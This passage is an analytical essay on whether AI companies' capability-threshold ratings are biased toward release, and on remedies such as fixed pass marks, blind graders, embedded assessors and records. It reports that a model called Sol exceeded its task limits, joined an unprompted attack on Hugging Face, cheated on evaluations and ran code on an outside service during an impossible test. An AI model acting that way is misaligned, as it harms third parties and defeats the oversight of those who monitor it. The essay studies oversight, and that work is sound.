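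Johnson also noted that OpenAI could disagree. The first definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

The experts' argument is stronger under the second definition, which doesn't mention severity. Nobody had even given the models the goal of attacking Hugging Face. But that definition requires a "hardened" target and a "novel" strategy, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the attack met either condition. It's also unclear how much of the attack Sol could have managed without the stronger model.

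VulnLMP mainly tested for the first definition. For the second, OpenAI had mixed results from outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, but the network was small and weakly defended. In Irregular's tests, Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once but still struggled against hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it also found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems.

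There were also warnings before July 9 that Sol would break out of a task's limits. METR (2026) reported on June 26 that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one of AISI's tests, which was impossible to pass honestly, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

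These warnings could be evidence of motivated reasoning only if the people who rated Sol knew about them and found reasons to set them aside. If the June 27 alert never reached them, OpenAI had a monitoring problem, and the rating was at worst an honest error. The warnings were also more about what Sol was inclined to do than about how hard a target it could defeat.

The best later evidence on Sol's ability favours OpenAI. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder simulated company network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, but Sol failed every time (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for the two Astra models.

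AISI doesn't sell these models, so it had no launch to protect. It also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so they can't explain Sol's failures. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. If the error affected Sol's attempts too, Sol failed despite the extra access.

Still, a run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't do something. Ten independent failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%, and a real attacker can keep trying. The network also tested one model working alone, only once, whereas Sol had a stronger partner in July.

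The evidence suggests that OpenAI's rating of Sol was defensible and may well have been right. The unreleased model is a better candidate for the Critical level, but OpenAI had not published a rating for it that could be counted as wrong.

### A possible wrong "above": the biology ratings of 2025

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July, partly because each company feared that its model could help a novice cause biological harm. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI models helped novices in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

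Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

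Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, so these results suggest that such tests overstated how much the models could help a beginner.

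But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

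After the study, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus. This could have let them choose a convenient result, but they made the change before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't tell which answer it would favour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial but had no authority over the design.

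The trial is evidence about typical novices, but a capability threshold is meant to prevent a catastrophe that a few unusual people might cause. Suppose a model enables 1 in 100 novices to complete a dangerous project that none could complete before. If 77 novices used the model in a trial, there would be a 46% chance that none of them succeeded. A determined attacker could also practise for much longer than the trial's participants, who had eight weeks and were not allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions.

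Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require anyone to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The models they list include Opus 4 but not ChatGPT agent, so the trial is direct evidence only about Anthropic's call.

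That call would be hard to score as an error anyway, because Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule the danger out, and that can be correct even if the model turns out to be harmless. But later evidence could disprove OpenAI's statement that Sol did not reach the Critical level. If companies keep wording their "above" calls as precautions and their "below" calls as findings, most of the false statements will be "below" calls, even if their staff are unbiased.

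### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Every possible error on the public record is disputed. GPT-4o's persuasion rating and the judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy might also have been wrong "below" calls, but OpenAI has an answer to each charge, and outsiders can't check those answers. Even three confirmed errors in the same direction would prove little, because three tosses of a fair coin all come up heads 12.5% of the time. Five errors out of five in the same direction would lower that figure to about 3%.

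Those figures also hold only if the errors are independent, which they often wouldn't be. OpenAI ruled out Critical capability in Terra and Luna, two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family, largely because it had done so for Sol. The three calls therefore rest on much the same evidence, and counting them separately would exaggerate how much anyone could learn from them.

The thresholds also change before anyone can check the calls. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI considers its framework, which mostly dates from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it now builds. New tests will follow the new definitions, so they may not show whether Sol met the old definition.

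Measurements of the same model can also shift. METR didn't consider its estimate of how long a task Sol could complete robust, because the figure depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Irregular reported in July that Sol succeeded on about 5% of its hard hacking challenges, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts Sol's rate on hard challenges at 17%. Irregular probably changed the challenges or the way it ran them. Someone checking OpenAI's rating against these scores would get a different impression from each.

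Safeguards make "above" calls particularly hard to check. If nobody builds a biological weapon with Opus 4, its safeguards may have worked or it may never have been capable of helping. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by testing a model with its safeguards off, as AISI and Hong et al. did, but they usually need the developer's cooperation. Once the developer has replaced the model, few people have a reason to test it.

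Even a complete list of errors would not give an error rate without the number of borderline calls. Three wrong "below" calls out of six borderline ones would be alarming, while three out of 300 would be reassuring. Outsiders can't count the borderline calls because developers rarely publish the interpretations they rejected.

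## What would reduce the bias, and what each remedy costs

Nobody has tested a remedy for biased capability judgments inside an AI company. The evidence comes from the experiments and professions already described, and from changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made to their procedures in 2026. It matters which step of the evaluation a remedy addresses, because fixing the pass mark does nothing about weak elicitation.

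### Making an "above" call cheaper

A company can weaken its staff's wish to judge a model below a capability threshold by reducing the consequences of judging it above. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy turned the security standards that would have forced a pause into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if Anthropic finds that a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological weapons, it plans to extend protections like its existing ones to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

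Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to set out the evidence, discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, because staff only have to describe the risk, whatever its level. Under the old policy, they would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that the safeguards were good enough.

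The precautionary decisions in 2025 to treat models as above a capability threshold fit his argument, since both companies had the safeguards for that level ready or nearly ready. But this doesn't show that the companies would have decided differently if the safeguards had cost more.

Critics reply that the judgment mattered because acting on it would have been costly. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act. They think a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would not prompt the same reaction. They still preferred the change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without a fixed point at which development stops, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that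 Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Karnofsky's account supports part of this criticism. He credits the old policy with getting busy teams across Anthropic to build defences against misuse that he believes the company would not otherwise have built. A threatened penalty can therefore distort a judgment and also motivate people to prepare. He would set ambitious but achievable goals to keep that motivation, but he admits that nobody yet knows whether this will work as well.

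Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without restoring the old promise. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause. It also still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models above the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Staff could therefore still have a reason to want a model judged below that threshold, or to believe that a competitor is close behind or has weak protections.

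If a company may release a model above a threshold whenever the benefits justify the risk, motivated reasoning can also shift from the model's capabilities to that trade-off. The wish to release can lead the company to overestimate the benefits and to believe too readily that competitors would create the same danger anyway. When the argument about competitors plays a "major role" in a decision, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors, but someone has to decide what counts as major.

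### Fixing pass marks before the results arrive

Setting criteria in advance leaves evaluators less discretion to decide which scores are alarming and what a threshold's wording means. In the hiring experiments, discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their criteria first. An AI company could write down its pass marks, survey questions and interpretation of the threshold before anyone sees a score. Anthropic set a pass mark for its survey on Claude Opus 4.5 but not for the one on Opus 4.6.

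Anthropic's first policy was much more rigid, and in October 2024 the company listed the ways it had fallen short of the policy's requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline because staff were improving their elicitation, and meeting the deadline would have produced a worse test. Staff had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones they considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment. Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

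The same list includes a lapse that a stricter checklist might have prevented. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have made the models look much weaker than they were. But the omission could only have lowered their scores, so any error would have favoured release.

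Karnofsky objects to rigid rules because AI changes quickly, so a company can end up bound to commitments that no longer improve safety and that staff follow only to the letter. That is a good reason not to fix a test two years ahead, but the objection is much weaker when a company sets a pass mark two weeks ahead. A team can choose new tests for every model and still commit to them before it sees that model's scores.

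If the team later finds a real fault, it should be able to change the mark, but it would need to record when it did so, who had already seen the results, and what the verdict would have been under the old mark. This would take some staff time, and the company would sometimes have to publish an embarrassing result beside its explanation.

Anthropic already logs changes to its policy, which lets outsiders see whether its definitions become stricter or looser. In February 2026, its threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the rate of progress, which is probably harder to double, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

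Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective scale of training by nine in a normal year. Two years of progress in one would multiply it by 81, which shows how demanding this standard is. The April choice and the July decision not to count steady progress both made an "above" call less likely than the alternative readings would have. Two decisions, each with a sensible reason, are weak evidence of bias, but critics can track such decisions only because Anthropic published them.

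### Hiding the launch date from the first readers

In the advice experiment, people gave less self-serving advice when they saw the evidence before they knew which answer would pay. An AI company could apply this by not telling the first people who read a result when the model is due for release or what the result would trigger.

A company can't realistically hide an upcoming launch from everyone who tests a model. People who try to draw out the model's full ability work with it for weeks and usually know that a launch is coming. But the company could hide information from people with narrower jobs. A grader could score a mix of transcripts from the new model and older ones without knowing which were which. Outside experts could set a pass mark without seeing any scores. Hong and colleagues did something similar in their laboratory trial, when they lowered a pass mark before they knew which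 participants had used AI.

The drawback of using graders who know less about a model is that they make more honest mistakes. A grader who has never worked with the model may not notice that it found a shortcut through a task. She may also recognise the new model from its style, or because it is better. Hiding the launch date from her also doesn't prevent a testing team from stopping its elicitation too early.

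Even if a company let informed staff make the decision, it could use blind readers to measure the staff's bias. Suppose both groups read the same 20 ambiguous results. The informed staff read 14 as "below", the answer that favours release, and the blind readers read nine that way. The groups disagree about seven results, and the informed staff chose "below" for six of them. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would favour release about 6% of the time.

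That would be only suggestive. If the same pattern held over 100 results, 30 of 35 disagreements would favour release, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the results are independent. Both groups would also need the same technical information, because otherwise the informed staff might disagree because they knew more about the model, and they might be right.

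Another option is to judge models on a schedule independent of launches. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a fixed four-week period. Anthropic's Risk Reports also follow a calendar schedule. But Anthropic must still publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, so many of the most important judgments will still be made at launch.

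### Bringing in people who don't depend on the launch

An outside reviewer who receives a finished report sees few of the choices that produced it. Under its formal procedure, Anthropic sends reviewers a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. An assessor who works inside the company could see staff choose tests, stop elicitation and recheck results.

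In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies their inner workings.

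| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Employee-like, for six METR staff | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots, including four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

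EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't block the team's conclusions.

METR published its first results under this arrangement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

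Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because evidence that AI is speeding up research may also show competitors how to do it. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the kind of evidence that motivated reasoning can distort.

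In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. For its formal external reviews, Anthropic excludes anyone who has a financial interest in the company or is a relative, partner or housemate of an employee, but it doesn't exclude friends.

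Payment may also make evaluators dependent on the companies they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Refusing fees may not remove the problem entirely because, as Karnofsky has pointed out, Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review it.

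Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully under a package of changes that included random assignment and payment from a central fund. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted those two changes, since each still chooses its own assessors. Embedded assessors take up staff time and create another way for secrets to leak. Access alone isn't enough. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

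OpenAI's arrangement has drawn more criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and is glad the programme exists at all, but agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge.

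A larger limitation is that neither Transluce nor Apollo Research has the job of checking whether OpenAI was right to place a model below High or Critical. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Both projects are useful, and Apollo Research can at least explain publicly what its terms prevented it from doing.

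### Keeping a record as the call is made

The other remedies are hard to check without a record of what staff did. Final reports leave out most of what would reveal a bias, so a useful record would include:

- the pass marks, and what staff expected each test to show, written before the results
- the first reading of every result, even if staff later replaced it
- every recheck, the reason for it, and which results nobody rechecked
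- the elicitation methods that staff tried, and why they stopped
- any changes to a test or definition, with the verdict under the old version
- disagreements, in the words of the people who disagreed

The written expectations would help outsiders distinguish motivated checking from sensible checking. Suppose a team rechecks 12 of 15 "above" results (80%) but only three of 25 "below" results (12%). If staff had predicted "below" almost every time, the "above" results were surprising and deserved more attention. But if they had predicted "above" for most of the 25 "below" results, they should have rechecked many more of those.

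METR preserved its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and published an appendix listing how the updated review differed. Some evidence suggests that written explanations also affect behaviour inside a company. Karnofsky, who worked on the report justifying Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4, found that writing it exposed the weakest parts of the argument. Later, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

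Keeping records takes time, and staff who expect that lawyers may read them may write down fewer doubts or discuss them only in person. A company could reduce this problem by showing the full record to embedded assessors and its board instead of publishing it, though a court might still demand it. Records also can't include alternatives nobody thought of.

Existing complaint systems don't address this bias. Anthropic lets employees anonymously report possible breaches of its policy and promises to investigate and document each report. But an employee who thinks her colleagues read an ambiguous score too favourably may not be able to point to any rule they broke.

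California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose or keep some of the relevant information. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it redacts a required document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Williams and Freund note that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, broadly similar in content to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

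SB 53 does not require a developer to keep its first readings, its rechecks or a list of the interpretations it rejected. Its ban on misleading statements also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption would probably cover a biased but defensible reading that an evaluator sincerely believes.
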